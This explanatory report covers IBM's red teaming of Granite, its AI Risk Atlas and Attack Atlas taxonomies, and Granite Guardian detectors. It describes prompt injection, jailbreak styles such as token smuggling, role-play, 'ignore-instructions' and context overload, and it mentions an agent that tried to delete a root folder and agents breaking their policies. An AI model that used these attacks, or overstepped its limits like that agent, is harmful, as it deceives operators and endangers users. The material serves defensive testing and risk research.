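# IBM's red teaming of its Granite models, and the attack taxonomies and risk detectors built from it

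## Background: Granite, red teaming and guardrail models

Granite is a family of language models that IBM develops for business use. IBM red teams these models, meaning it attacks them on purpose to find failures before others do. It also publishes catalogues of AI risks and of prompt attacks, and it trains Granite Guardian, a separate family of models that check whether a prompt or response shows a specified risk. Anyone may download both families and use them commercially under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

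### Who uses Granite, and why IBM publishes safety tools

The language models in the newest release, Granite 4.2, have about 3, 8 or 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*. The largest commercial models are many times bigger. IBM has favoured small models for years. Two early ones, Granite 13b.instruct and Granite 13b.chat, could each run on a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Omdia's *IBM gets down to business with Granite large language model update*. IBM favours small models because they are cheap to run, and IBM Research argues in *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* that cost and speed often matter as much as performance in business settings.

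The customers IBM advertises include the US Open tennis tournament, which uses Granite to produce commentary for hundreds of matches, and ESPN's fantasy sports app, which serves 12 million fans. They also include the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which has built Granite models into its AI Factory development tools. IBM picked these examples itself, so they are weak evidence about the typical user. Download counts are a little more informative. On 1 December 2026, IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed between 31,000 and 55,000 downloads for each of the three standard models. The same models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on one's own computer, had between 254,000 and 296,000 each. Much Granite use therefore probably happens on machines where IBM cannot see what users type or what the model replies.

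A company that serves a model only from its own data centres can screen the traffic there. IBM cannot do so for a copy on a customer's server, so any filter has to be supplied with the download. This is one reason for a supplier to publish safety tools along with its models. Trust is also a selling point. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* presents the company's open guardrails and red-teaming tools as support for the open-source community, alongside its security features and governance certificate. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* says outright that the certificate, which covers how IBM manages AI development, was meant to convince businesses that they could trust open models. Guardian also works with any language model, so IBM can offer it to firms that have already chosen a competitor's.

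### Red teaming and prompt attacks

A red teamer picks something the model should not do, writes or generates prompts meant to make the model do it, sends them, and checks each reply. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, so 14 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 7 percent. The rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried and on who or what judged the replies, so rates from different tests are seldom comparable. Some attacks are a single message. In an adaptive multi-turn attack, the attacker chooses each message based on the model's last reply. IBM tests its Granite language models with both kinds of attack, using ARES, an open-source framework for automated red teaming from IBM Research.

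Good performance in daily use is weak evidence that a model will withstand attack. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from IBM's software subsidiary Red Hat, starts with a company chatbot that answers questions, summarises documents and helps new staff. It then introduces garak, a scanner that probes models for weaknesses.

For example, a garden shop might have a chatbot on its website. The shop's developer gives the underlying model a system prompt, a standing set of instructions to answer questions about plants, orders and returns, stay polite, and decline everything else. A student then types a message claiming that the shop has cancelled those instructions and turned the chatbot into a homework tutor. If the chatbot writes the student's essay, the student has carried out a direct prompt injection, in which text from the user overrides the application's instructions.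 No one is harmed, though the shop pays for the essay, and another visitor might use the same weakness to make the chatbot promise a discount that the shop never offered.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in data the model reads. For example, the shop's chatbot might read customer reviews before recommending a fertiliser, and a seller might hide a sentence in one review telling the chatbot to recommend the seller's brand. The customer asking about fertiliser has no part in the attack and sees no sign of it. The model receives the shop's instructions and the review as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow.

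A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. The student's request for an essay is not a jailbreak, because most general-purpose models would write the essay and only the shop's instructions ruled it out. A prompt that got the chatbot to write abuse about another customer would be a jailbreak, because the model's maker trained it to refuse such requests regardless of the shop's instructions.

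IBM uses the term more loosely. Its Guardian documentation defines jailbreaking as deliberate manipulation of an AI to generate "harmful, undesired, or inappropriate content", and "undesired" could cover the essay too. In the documentation's mild example, a user asks the model to play a rude doctor and diagnose a headache, and Guardian flags the request. The newer definition, in IBM Research's model card *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (the technical description that accompanies the release), refers to the deliberate evasion of built-in safeguards or ethical boundaries. Neither list of built-in criteria has a separate entry for prompt injection. The jailbreak criterion may not cover the fertiliser review, so a shop that wants to catch it may have to write its own criterion, which Guardian allows.

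### Risks and attacks

A risk is something that could go wrong, and an attack is a way someone makes it go wrong. One risk for the garden shop is that the chatbot gives out a customer's home address. An attacker might get the address by posing as a courier or planting instructions in a review, but the chatbot might also disclose it without an attack, by confusing two orders. A single attack can also lead to several harms. A user who persuades the chatbot to play a character without rules might get it to swear or falsely promise a refund.

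IBM catalogues risks and attacks separately. The AI Risk Atlas groups the risks of AI systems by where they arise, and the Attack Atlas groups single-turn prompt attacks by style. The shop's manager would use the Risk Atlas to decide what the chatbot must never do, while a tester would use the Attack Atlas to find attacks to try. IBM's tools separate the two less strictly. Guardian's built-in criteria include jailbreaking, a kind of attack, alongside violence and profanity, which are kinds of content.

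### Guardrail models

A guardrail model checks another model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks the risky ones. In the shop, it could check the student's message before it reaches the chatbot, and the chatbot's reply before it reaches the student. Guardian gives a yes or no on one stated criterion at a time, and the shop's own software decides whether to refuse the message, pass it to a human, or only record it.

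The need grows when the chatbot is an agent, meaning a model that can operate other software. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, points out that an agent, such as one handling customer service for a bank, may call its tools correctly, follow its system prompt and answer questions in its field, and still be unsafe to put in front of users.

In the developer's tutorial *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me*, k33g (2026) sorts Guardian's uses into conversation safety, the quality of answers drawn from documents, and errors in an agent's tool calls. The document checks apply to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. Guardian can judge whether those documents support the response, a property called groundedness. If the shop's returns policy allows 14 days and the chatbot tells a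 customer 30, the reply is ungrounded, even if it is polite and harmless.

The shop can replace a separate checker without changing the chatbot, and a message that manipulates the chatbot will not necessarily manipulate a second model with a different task. But Guardian is also a language model, and IBM Research warns that adversarial attacks may cause it to produce unexpected or unsafe output. Each check also takes time and computing power. IBM recommends the main Guardian models for uses such as monitoring and spot checks, and offers a much smaller model, with 38 million parameters, for detecting hate, abuse and profanity where speed or cost is critical.

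### How to measure a detector

A detector can fail by missing something risky or by flagging something harmless. Suppose the garden shop collects 1,000 messages, has its staff label 100 of them as risky, and runs a guardrail model on all 1,000. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
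| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of risky messages that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 125, or 0.64. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 0.05. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

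which comes to 0.71 in this case. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that flags every message has perfect recall, but with a precision of 0.10 its F1 is only 0.18.

F1 also depends on how common risky messages are. Suppose the shop runs the same detector on 10,000 messages, of which 100 are risky. At unchanged rates, it still catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision falls to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24, although the detector is no worse than before. Benchmarks often contain a much larger share of risky items than a real shop's traffic, so a customer cannot expect a published F1 to hold in use. This also applies to the aggregate F1 of 0.79 on safety benchmarks that IBM Research reports in Guardian 4.1's model card.

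For hallucinations (invented or unsupported content), the card instead gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the detector correctly lets through. In the example, it is the average of 0.80 and 0.95, or 0.875. Balanced accuracy does not change when risky messages become rarer, and random guessing gives 0.5.

All these figures assume a fixed cut-off between "flag" and "let through". Many detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more risky messages but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that the detector scores a random risky message above a random harmless one. For example, if three risky messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4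 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one risky and one harmless message. The risky message scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. AUC measures how well a detector ranks messages but doesn't show whether its operator has picked a sensible cut-off.

### Releases up to December 2026

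- **September 2024:** IBM Research publishes the Attack Atlas.
- **October 2024:** IBM releases Granite 3.0 and, on 21 October, the first Granite Guardian. NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024) describes the training data as human annotations together with synthetic (machine-generated) data "informed by internal red-teaming".
- **February 2025:** Granite 3.2 appears with Guardian models that, according to IBM (2025), match the performance of the 3.1 versions at 30 percent less size.
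- **March 2025:** IBM researchers publish a paper on the AI Risk Atlas.
- **October 2025:** IBM releases Granite 4.0 on 2 October, a Thursday, as Crouse reported in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (2025). In its announcement IBM mentions a recent partnership with HackerOne on a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.
- **April 2026:** Granite 4.1 follows on 29 April, the date in IBM's *Granite-4.1-8B* (2026). The release includes Guardian 4.1, which replaces Guardian 3.3.
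- **August 2026:** IBM introduces Granite 4.2 on 25 August, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

As of early December 2026, the current language models are Granite 4.2 and the current detector is Guardian 4.1. The number 5.0 has caused some confusion. IBM's trust page uses it only in the instructions for checking the cryptographic signatures that show a file came from IBM, and IBM's Hugging Face listing of 1 December has no language models with that number. The Granite models numbered 5.0 are two speech models, which IBM Research released together with Granite 4.2, and a document-reading model, Granite Vision 5.0 4B, which Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026) covered on 2 December.

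Guardian is thus one release behind the language models. IBM built Guardian 4.1 by further training Granite 4.1 8B. The sample code in IBM's Guardian documentation still loads version 3.3, so a developer who copies it unchanged gets the previous detector.

A red teamer's finding can protect a customer through Guardian only after IBM places the attack in a category, turns it into labelled training examples and trains a detector on them. The customer must then download that detector or buy a product that contains it.

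## IBM's catalogue of AI risks

The risks in IBM's AI Risk Atlas range from biased training data to job losses. AI Atlas Nexus, an open-source tool that IBM originally called Risk Atlas Nexus, links these risks to other organisations' catalogues and to tests and mitigations.

### From an ethics paper to the Atlas

The Atlas began as *Foundation models* (2024), a paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board, which reviews the company's AI policies, research and products. The paper lists 49 risks of foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It groups them into input risks, output risks and "challenges", which cover legal, organisational and social problems. Each entry has a short definition, a reason for concern and a label. "Traditional" risks also affect older kinds of AI, "amplified" ones get worse with foundation models, and "new" ones come from the models' ability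 to generate content. For 28 of the risks, the paper also gives a real example, usually from the press.

IBM then turned the list into an online reference. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues explain in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) that the company wanted a common vocabulary for AI risks, a way to spot risks that still lacked good measurements or mitigations, and a basis for deciding which risks matter for which use. A customer who concludes that a risk does not apply can record that decision as part of its governance.

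The online version sorts risks by where they arise. Training data risks include poisoned data and laws against moving data across borders. Inference risks arise when someone uses the trained model, for example by typing a jailbreak or pasting confidential information into a prompt. Output risks include invented facts and abuse. Non-technical risks include unclear legal responsibility, poor testing and harm to the environment.

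IBM groups the entries in each category into dimensions such as fairness, privacy or robustness, and the same dimension can appear in several categories. Someone responsible for privacy at the garden shop would look in three categories to find the risks from personal information in training data, customers' prompts and the chatbot's replies.

The catalogue nearly doubled between February 2024 and July 2025. The March 2025 figures below come from counting the definitions at the end of the Atlas paper, and the July figures come from adding up the numbers in a diagram in the paper's revised version.

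| Category | February 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Inference | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Output | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Non-technical ("challenges" in 2024) | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Agentic | – | – | 22 |
| Total | 49 | 67 | 95 |

Prompt attacks account for part of the growth. The Ethics Board had a single entry for all of them in 2024 and four by March 2025: prompt injection, jailbreaking, prompt leaking (extracting the system prompt) and prompt priming (supplying text that steers the model towards similar text). The July diagram has nine. The March 2025 list omits one risk the board listed in 2024, the use of people's data without their informed consent, even where the law allows it.

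Most of the 67 risks in IBM's March 2025 list are not unique to generative AI. IBM labels 24 as specific to it, 32 as amplified by it, and 11 as traditional.

IBM has kept editing since July 2025. Entries that Nexus loaded that November carry a revision date of 22 October.

### How IBM added agentic risks

The 22 agentic entries likely come from IBM's *AI agents*, which the Ethics Board published in March 2025, four months before the revised Atlas paper. IBM's slide deck *Agentic AI* lists 13 risks and 10 challenges under similar headings and refers readers to the Atlas. These risks and challenges include redundant actions, infinite feedback loops and attacks on the outside resources an agent uses.

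Some of these entries adapt older ones. IBM's *Over- or under-reliance on AI agents* closely follows the general entry on over-reliance, but concerns trust in an agent's behaviour instead of a model's output. IBM treats agents separately because they choose their own tools and sources, which makes it harder for users to judge how far to trust them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue for AI auditors, describes itself as one of the first major audit-oriented taxonomies with a full agentic category, and names the Atlas as another taxonomy with such a category.

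For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had worked on risks in agents for users. They sorted the developers' concerns using the Atlas as a baseline and found ten agentic risks. The Atlas did not fully capture three of them: agents breaking their stated policies, compounding errors and compounding delays.

These gaps are significant. Eight developers raised policy violations, and one described an agent's constraints as "not really constraints". Compounding errors matter because agents work in many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, it completes ten steps without error only about 60 percent of the time. There may be more than three gaps, because the developers had rated the relevance of the Atlas's agentic risks before their interviews, which may have drawn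 their attention to those risks. Still, seven of the ten risks fit, a fair result for a category less than a year old.

### One entry, from definition to mitigation

A typical entry is "toxic output", which IBM defines as hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content from a model, including behaviour such as bullying. IBM places it in the output category and the value alignment dimension, and labels it specific to generative AI. IBM warns that such content can harm the model's users.

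The Ethics Board's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023, Forbes reported that the chatbot had given users snide and angry replies and had called screenshots of its own conversations fabricated. A separate entry, "spreading toxicity", covers people who deliberately use a model to produce such content. It would apply if a visitor used the garden shop's chatbot to write insults about a neighbour, whereas the first entry would apply if the chatbot insulted a customer unprompted.

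In its 2024 paper, IBM listed mitigations for foundation models in general, without assigning them to particular risks. The one most relevant to toxic output is filtering hate speech and profanity out of the training data. Others include human review of outputs, ethics reviews of projects, diverse teams and hiring IBM Consulting.

Nexus gives more specific suggestions, though indirectly. In the record that IBM printed in its quick-start guide in November 2025, toxic output has no detector or recommended action of its own, but it has two close matches in the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The first, dangerous, violent or hateful content, has 30 recommended actions, and the second, obscene, degrading or abusive content, has 14. Eleven actions appear in both lists, so the shop's manager would have 33 to consider.

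Many of the actions may be irrelevant. The first NIST category also covers radicalising content and instructions for self-harm, and the second includes synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A shop whose text-only chatbot sometimes swears would have to work out which actions address its problem.

### Where the entries come from

IBM attributes the Atlas to prior research, real-world examples and experts in the field. Neither the Ethics Board paper nor the Atlas paper gives a search method, a rule for including a risk or a source for each entry, so readers cannot tell how much research, examples and experts each contributed. Expert judgement inside IBM clearly played a large part. The 2024 Ethics Board paper credits 25 contributors, and at least three of them (Michael Hind, David Piorkowski and Kush Varshney) later co-wrote the Atlas paper.

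The stated sources do not include red teaming, though some of the experts may have learned of risks through it. The 2024 paper illustrates prompt attacks with an attack found by researchers outside IBM. In July 2023, The New York Times reported that these researchers had got models past their guardrails by adding a short piece of text to prompts. They developed their methods on open models and found that the methods also worked on closed ones.

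An entry in the March 2025 list has a name, a definition, a concern, a category, a label and some identifiers. It has no field for how often a risk occurs, how severe it is or which models it affects. The jailbreaking entry would be the same whether IBM's testers jailbroke a Granite model in 1 percent of attempts or in 60 percent. Testers can therefore use the Atlas to decide what to look for, but they cannot record their results in it. This is reasonable for a shared vocabulary.

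At least two entries in the March 2025 list contain mistakes. "Extraction attack" is defined as an attribute inference attack, in which someone uses a model to infer sensitive facts about people in its training data. The term usually refers to copying a model or its training data through repeated queries, so a tester who relied on this entry would run the wrong test. The entry on prompt priming describes the dangers of jailbreaking instead of those of priming. Both mistakes look like copying errors.

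Lee and colleagues describe existing catalogues of agentic risks, including the Atlas, as mainly top-down, because they come from governance frameworks, experts and earlier taxonomies. One developer in their study had an agent that IBM's cybersecurity team flagged for trying to find and delete a root folder. Incidents like this could show IBM which entries to add or revise, but it has not published a process for using them to update the Atlas.

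### How Nexus links the catalogues

AI Atlas Nexus is meant to let a company that has already sorted its risks under another catalogue translate between that catalogue and IBM's, so it doesn't have to start again.

IBM started with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they can relate to each other. In IBM's ontology, a risk can belong to a taxonomy, resemble another risk, and have controls and tests. A control is either an action for people to take or a detector, such as one of Granite Guardian's criteria. The developers wrote the ontology in LinkML, a data description language that software can convert into other standard formats. They based its concept of risk on two standards, the AI Risk Ontology and the Data Privacy Vocabulary.

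They then stored each catalogue as data in this common structure. IBM's *Concepts* lists several of these catalogues. The top ten from OWASP, a security group, covers vulnerabilities in applications built on language models, and NIST's framework includes recommended actions. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many earlier frameworks, and AILuminate is a safety benchmark with its own hazard categories. Nexus also includes Guardian's risk list.

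The next step was to map risks in one catalogue to risks in another, using a standard called SSSOM that records the type of each match. A match can be exact, close, broader, narrower or just related. For example, NIST's information security category is a broader match for the Atlas entry on evasion attacks, while the Atlas entry on environmental impact has an exact match in NIST.

Scripts combine the catalogues and mappings into a knowledge graph, a network in which each risk is a point and each relation is a link. A developer can look up a risk with a few lines of Python and follow its links to other catalogues, tests and mitigations. Organisations can also add their own risks and mappings.

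### What mapping loses

On 27 November 2025, Nexus loaded 556 entries as risks. The number of distinct risks is smaller, because several catalogues include some of the same risks and some entries are only categories. The MIT repository also classifies risks by who or what causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and when they occur. Nexus stores these classifications as risks, with names such as "AI", "Other" and "Post-deployment".

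Most links are also weak. Toxic output has 13 links to other catalogues. None is an exact match, two are close matches, and 11 are only related, including three that lead to those MIT classifications. A weak link is harmless if a person reads it as a suggestion, but software that follows every link will retrieve many irrelevant entries.

Matching entries across two catalogues can hide differences between risks. An early Atlas page listed OWASP's "overreliance" as related to hallucination, although the Atlas's own entry on over-reliance would have been a better match. Hallucination is an error by the model, while over-reliance is an error by the person who believes it. A company could reduce hallucination by giving the model better documents, and over-reliance by training its staff.

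Other links appear to be wrong. Nexus lists the Atlas entry "human exploitation" as a narrower form of NIST's obscene and abusive content, but that entry concerns poor pay and working conditions for the people who help train AI models. Someone may have matched the names without comparing the definitions. The same output links AILuminate's violent crimes category to Guardian's groundedness criterion, which has nothing to do with violence.

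*AI Atlas Nexus*, IBM's public description of the tool, calls the mappings "proposed", and they are best treated as proposals. Agreement between catalogues is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow from each other. For example, Nexus links toxic output to a risk from the governance company Credo AI that has "(IBM, 2024)" in its name, so that risk probably came from IBM.

### From a described use to a list of risks

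The garden shop cannot tell from a list of 95 risks which ones to worry about. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk catalogues in general have this weakness, and that risks should be selected according to how a model is used. Hallucination is serious when a model summarises a legal contract but may be irrelevant when it suggests ideas for a story.

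IBM researchers had already worked on the problem in Usage Governance Advisor, a 2024 system that identifies and ranks risks for an intended use, recommends tests and proposes mitigations. Nexus offers similar functions as open-source software. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, describe how its online demonstration works:

1. The user describes the intended use in ordinary language, chooses a catalogue and picks a language model to act as judge.
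2. The judge reasons through the description and selects the risks from that catalogue that seem to apply.
3. Nexus looks up each selected risk in the knowledge graph and shows its definition, related risks, controls and benchmarks.
4. The user reviews the list and can download it for colleagues or for use in other software.

In the researchers' example, a user describes a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms and gives advice based on a patient's history. The risks returned include data privacy, information integrity and confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination. The user can then open the entry for confabulation to see the mitigations and tests linked to it.

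The language model saves the user the tedious work of comparing a description with every entry in a catalogue, including entries the user has never heard of, and it can repeat the comparison whenever the plan changes. But it can miss risks when the description is incomplete. If the garden shop describes a chatbot that answers questions about plants and orders, but leaves out that it reads customer reviews, the model is unlikely to select an injection hidden in a review. It also can't select a risk that the chosen catalogue lacks, such as the compounding errors that IBM's developers worried about.

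A manager reviewing the list can easily delete an irrelevant risk, but can notice a missing one only if they already know about it. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that few people in an organisation know the whole field, and that knowledge about an AI system is usually spread across many roles. They therefore want a framework to assign each risk to the part of the system that causes it and to the stage of development at which someone can assess it. A single description typed by one person does not make these assignments, although Nexus can also help staff fill in longer compliance questionnaires.

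The 2026 system paper does not evaluate whether Nexus selects the right risks. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the demonstration, positive informal feedback, and strong customer interest after an exploratory integration with one of IBM's main products, but none of these measure accuracy. A basic test would give the same descriptions to Nexus and to a panel of experts, then measure how many of the experts' risks Nexus found and how many of Nexus's selections the experts accepted. Another useful test would measure how much the list changes with a different judge or a slightly reworded description.

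These errors matter more as other tools build on the results. An extension passes the risks that Nexus selects to ARES, IBM's red-teaming framework, which can then test a system for them. In *GAF-Guard* (2025), AI agents use Nexus to identify an application's risks. Bagehorn and colleagues say the agents then create monitors and detectors for those risks while the application runs. If the judge misses a risk at the start, nothing prompts the agents to build a monitor for it.

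## IBM's taxonomy of prompt attacks

*Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) sorts prompt attacks by how the attacker writes the prompt, dividing them into five styles with 25 sub-types. It also includes advice for people who attack or defend AI applications as part of their job.

### The five styles

A direct instruction is a plain request for something the model should refuse. This style has no sub-types, but it has an indirect variant, in which the attacker places the request in outside data such as a website.

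Encoded interactions disguise the request so that safeguards miss it but the model still understands it. Payload splitting breaks the request into harmless-looking parts for the model to reassemble. Token smuggling hides the request in a code such as Morse. Obfuscation replaces the words that would reveal it with pseudonyms or makes the model work them out from a puzzle. An attacker can also add typing errors, embed the request in another task, or use slang, a dialect or a language that was rare in the model's training data. Output encoding disguises the answer by asking for it in a particular writing style, or as a data file or program.

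Social hacking uses the tricks that con artists use on people. The attacker may ask the model to play a character, describe an imaginary or historical setting in which the usual rules do not apply, or use persuasion techniques from psychology. In other sub-types, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with words of agreement, or includes an invented conversation in which a model has already complied. The student who tells the garden shop's chatbot that the shop has cancelled its instructions is using a sub-type called "ignore-instructions".

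Context overload fills the prompt with material that makes the model more likely to comply. The material may be a long series of examples in which a model answers harmful requests, a phrase repeated many times, or irrelevant detail that distracts from the request.

Specialized tokens are strings of characters, usually meaningless to people, that an algorithm has found to weaken a model's safeguards. In July 2023, The New York Times reported on researchers who used this style of attack.

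An attacker can also combine several styles in one prompt, which the paper calls a mixed technique.

### Why the Attack Atlas sorts by form

The Attack Atlas sorts attacks by style, regardless of the harm the attacker wants to cause or whether a person or a program wrote the prompt. The same role-play might get a chatbot to insult a customer or to explain how to make a weapon, so a list sorted by harm would have to repeat the role-play under both. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can both use any of the styles. According to Rawat and colleagues, they differ mainly in what the attacker has to know. A jailbreak requires knowing the model's safeguards, a direct injection requires knowing the application's task, and an indirect injection requires knowing the outside sources the model reads.

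Sorting attacks by form helps defenders because different styles call for different filters. Elaborate role-play is often easy to detect, since it tends to be long and use distinctive language. A simple rule can catch a malicious web address. If the garden shop accepts only short messages in English, it may not need a defence against context overload or Morse code.

The paper also gives some statistical support for the styles. It measures how similar the prompts in public attack datasets are to one another. Prompts within a dataset were similar, but different datasets had little in common, and prompts within each group were more alike when the datasets were grouped by style. This evidence is modest because the paper does not compare grouping by style with grouping by harm or origin, or test whether two people would assign the same prompt to the same style.

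Two people might well classify the same attack differently, because the styles overlap. According to the paper, specialized tokens are a kind of encoding, and a very long role-play resembles context overload. It is also hard to say how many examples turn social hacking into context overload, since an invented conversation in which a model complies counts as the first, but a long series of examples of compliance counts as the second.

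The overlap affects results reported by style, because a detector's score for social hacking depends on which borderline prompts the tester assigned to that style. It matters little when a tester uses the list for ideas, or when a developer only needs to label a prompt as an attack.

### What a single message leaves out

The Attack Atlas covers only attacks that fit in one message. It excludes multi-turn attacks, in which someone might start with harmless questions and move towards a forbidden one in small steps, so that no single message looks suspicious. It also excludes attacks through images and sound. The Attack Atlas calls itself a starting point and says that it should later include both.

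In IBM's *When AI chatbots break bad*, IBM's Chenta Lee argues that single-message attacks are a more pressing concern than attacks in several steps, because they are easier. His example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to mislead hiring software and gets no chance to send a second message.

This argument is weaker for a chatbot, since anyone who can send it one message can usually send ten. *FERRET* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, cites earlier research showing that dividing a request among several messages instead of sending it in one, or the reverse, can change the success rate significantly. A garden shop that tested only the five styles would know little about how its chatbot behaves late in a long conversation.

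### What to test first

Rawat and colleagues advise testers to begin with the purpose of the application. An online shop's chatbot needs tests with abusive messages from customers, while a tool that summarises a company's internal documents probably does not. Whether an answer is harmful also depends on where the application is used. Instructions for building a bomb are dangerous from a public chatbot but may be relevant to a defence organisation's work.

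Testers cannot try every attack, so they have to choose. If the garden shop worried about ten harms and tried each of the 25 sub-types in five wordings, it would need 1,250 prompts before it combined any styles. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the system prompt or the documents that the chatbot reads. The paper recommends testing likely and severe attacks first. It cites earlier security research which found that real attackers prefer simple methods that need few resources. An attacker needs only a keyboard and some imagination to try persuasion, while the algorithms that search for specialized tokens often need computing power and access to the model's internal values.

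This reasoning applies less well to Granite than to a closed model. Anyone can download Granite, so an attacker already has the necessary access, and the smaller versions need little computing power. Automation has also made elaborate attacks easier since 2024. In *AMT-X* (2026), a language model writes each of the attacker's messages in a long conversation, so a person no longer has to.

Estimates of likelihood are also based on little data. IBM's security testers rank attacks by difficulty and look for the types most likely to occur in practice, but IBM's *Mapping attacks on generative AI to business impact* acknowledges that few real attacks on AI have been reported. Unlikely attacks can still be severe, and the Attack Atlas paper says that companies must evaluate these too, for legal and ethical reasons.

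Testers must also decide what counts as success. Academic researchers often stop once an attack has worked, and they compete for high success rates. A company should expect some attacks to work and needs to know how much harm they could do. If a model asked for malware produces code that does not run, a benchmark may still count it as a jailbreak, although the code endangers nobody.

Automatic scoring also introduces errors. A common method searches the reply for refusal phrases. It misses attacks where the model apologises but still gives the harmful answer, and it counts attacks as successful when the model rambles about something else. A second language model can take the meaning of a reply into account, but its judgement depends on its size and instructions, and the attack may manipulate it too. The garden shop might do better with its own narrow test, such as checking whether the chatbot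 promised a discount.

### Why defenders must catch failed attempts

Red teamers count the attacks that worked. A guardrail model that checks incoming messages runs before the chatbot replies, when it is not yet possible to tell whether an attack would work. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the guardrail should block attempted attacks, including those that would have failed.

An attack that fails once may succeed later, because language models can give different replies to the same prompt. If an attack works 2 percent of the time and each try is independent, someone who sends it 50 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The attacker can also change the spacing or translate the request into Spanish, and a filter that detects only the version that worked might miss the others.

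A detector trained only on successful attacks learns the weaknesses of the particular model they worked on. Failed attacks are also useful training examples, and automated red teaming can generate large numbers of both.

A filter that blocks attempts also blocks more messages that only look like attacks. For example, a parent might ask the garden shop's chatbot to pretend to be a talking sunflower for a child, which is harmless role-play. The paper warns that a guardrail that is highly sensitive to every style will refuse too much, and recommends testing guardrails on harmless prompts as well.

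### The 2024 detector experiment

The paper also tested how well five detectors recognised attacks. All five are now old, so their scores are of historical interest, but the experiment shows how much a detector's performance can depend on the test set.

Rawat and colleagues used 19 public datasets. Eleven supplied attacks, seven supplied harmless prompts, and one, XSTest, supplied both. They sampled up to 200 test prompts from each. The detectors were:

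- Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model from Meta
- Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial filter from Microsoft
- Vicuna-7b, an ordinary chat model that can only refuse
- SmoothLLM, a method that alters copies of a prompt slightly in order to break attacks that depend on exact characters
- BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to separate attacks from harmless prompts

The table groups the results by the style the paper assigns to each dataset. For styles with several datasets, it gives the lowest and highest share of attacks caught.

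| Style (number of datasets) | BERT | Llama Guard 2 | SmoothLLM | Vicuna-7b | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions (6) | 0.74–0.96 | 0.44–0.98 | 0.48–0.98 | 0.42–0.97 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Social hacking (4) | 0.82–0.99 | 0.03–0.81 | 0.20–0.84 | 0.14–0.69 | 0.01–0.87 |
| Specialized tokens (1) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Several styles (1) | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

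Llama Guard 2 caught 98% of the prompts in a set of direct harmful requests, but only 3% in a set of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. This is probably because Meta trained it to recognise harmful content. Many jailbreak prompts mainly set up a character or scenario and contain little that is itself harmful.

Azure did the opposite, missing almost every direct request but catching 79% of the same jailbreak prompts. In a later study, IBM used Azure's jailbreak detector. If IBM also used it in the 2024 experiment, a direct harmful request would pass because it contains no trick, and a customer would need another of Microsoft's filters to catch it.

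The results also vary greatly within a style. Among the social hacking datasets, Azure caught 87% and 79% of the attacks in two sets that people wrote, but 1% and 2% in two sets that software generated. A prompt's origin, which is not part of the Attack Atlas, may therefore affect detection as much as its style does. No dataset was devoted to encoded interactions or context overload, so the experiment provides little evidence about those two of the five styles.

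### BERT's head start

BERT has the best scores in most of the table, but it had an advantage over the other four detectors because the researchers trained only BERT on prompts from the test datasets. They trained it on 60 percent of the prompts from 17 of the 19 datasets, then tested it on other prompts from the same datasets. Prompts within a dataset are often alike. In one, many begin with nearly the same words, so a detector can score well by learning the opening phrase.

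The fairest comparison uses the two datasets that BERT was not trained on. BERT caught 71% of the attacks in ToxicChat, which mixes several styles, and 94% in MaliciousInstruct, a set of direct requests. The best of the other detectors caught 56% and 89%, respectively. BERT therefore kept its lead on unfamiliar data, but the comparison covers only two datasets, and MaliciousInstruct resembles some of BERT's training data.

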